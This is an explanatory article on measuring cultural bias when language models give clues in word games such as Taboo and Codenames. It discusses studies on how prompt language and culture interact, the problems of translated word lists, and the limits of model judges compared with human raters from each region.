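A tester who compares English clues for Americans with Hindi clues for Indians changes the language and the audience at the same time. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, show that language alone can affect a model's answers. They wrote 20 requests for advice on topics such as health and business, without mentioning a culture, and put them to five small and medium-sized models in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. After they translated the answers into English, a judge model could usually match an answer to the culture associated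 with its original language. Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew also scored lower for quality.

The judge had to assign every answer to one of six cultures, so some of the answers it labelled may have had little cultural content. Traces of the original language could also have survived translation and helped the judge.

In a second experiment, which did not depend on the judge, Jain and Chopra gave Qwen3-14B more than 750 factual questions about 29 regions in all six languages. Its accuracy differed significantly between languages (H = 45.5, where H is a test statistic that grows with the differences between groups). Adding random strings of characters to the questions lowered accuracy, but the choice of string made no significant difference (H = 1.02). Changing the language therefore had an effect beyond that of an arbitrary change to the prompt, though translation errors could have contributed.

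To separate the two influences, a tester can use four versions of the request:

- English, no country named
- English, India named
- Hindi, no country named
- Hindi, India named

Comparing the two English versions shows the effect of naming India, and comparing the two versions that name India shows the effect of the language. Guessers who read both languages can play all four, so a difference between versions is not due to different players. But Indians who are fluent in English may know more American associations than other Indians do, so the result may understate the problem for people who speak only Hindi.

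### Translated word lists

A word list can favour one culture before the model gives any clues. Uzor and colleagues point out that BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge, includes a question about the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people do not celebrate Thanksgiving.

In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) had nine models play 14 games, including Taboo and Codenames, in 30 languages. For Taboo, they built a separate word list for each language from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. They kept only target words with at least three closely related words, and used the three closest as the forbidden words. For Codenames, they instead had GPT-5.2 translate the English list and Claude Sonnet 4.5 check the translation. Native speakers checked the game files in only six of the languages.

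The researchers translated the Codenames list because the game needs common, unambiguous nouns, which automatic extraction can't guarantee. But translation carries the English choice of words into every language, so a Turkish board could still include "leprechaun", a figure from Irish folklore. It also removes double meanings. German has different words for a football match and a match that lights a candle, so the translator has to pick one, and a clue that relied on the other meaning no longer works. Using a separate list for each language avoids both problems, but one language may end up with easier words than another.

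GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 across the games in Maltese and 91.8 in English. But two copies of the same model played together, so the scores don't measure whether its clues would suit people in Malta.

Collecting words from people in each region, as in the first step, reduces the problem. The tester can then compare results by the region each word came from. If Indians do worse only on targets that Americans suggested, the gap more likely comes from the choice of words than from the clue giver.

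### Model judges that share the bias

Using a model to label clues is cheaper than paying raters, but a model trained on text similar to the clue generator's may miss the same problems. In *JuICE*, 44 people from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh looked for cultural and linguistic errors in stories, ideas and advice that models had written. One error was using jasmine as a pleasant city smell in a story set in Indonesia, where people associate the scent with funerals. A clue that relied on jasmine being a pleasant city smell would mislead Indonesian guessers.

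The best of ten model judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an F1 of only 0.51 at finding the errors, and no judge found more than 48% of those that people had spotted. The judges were worst at detecting when essential cultural context was missing. People missed errors too. They found about two per response on average, while the final collection, which includes model suggestions that two people confirmed, has about seven. Models can therefore usefully suggest problems if people make the final decision.

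A model can be a reliable judge of language but not of culture. Uzor and colleagues compared Gemini 2.0 Flash's ratings with their linguist's using kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Kappa was 0.83 for language quality but below 0.12 for cultural accuracy, which Gemini rated too leniently. With only one human rater, some of the disagreement could reflect that person's strictness.

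Judges do better when they can check an answer against a documented custom. Arif and colleagues had three annotators label answers without knowing the judges' verdicts, which model wrote each answer or what information the prompt included. Agreement with the annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.72 for one judge and 0.73 for the other, and in most disagreements the judge was stricter than the person. For clues, there is rarely such a record to check against unless association norms cover the word.

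Before relying on a model judge, a tester should have people from each region label a random sample of clues in the same blind way, then calculate the judge's agreement with each region's raters separately. An average of 75% could combine 90% agreement with American raters and 60% with Indian ones, and using that judge would hide much of the bias the test is meant to find.
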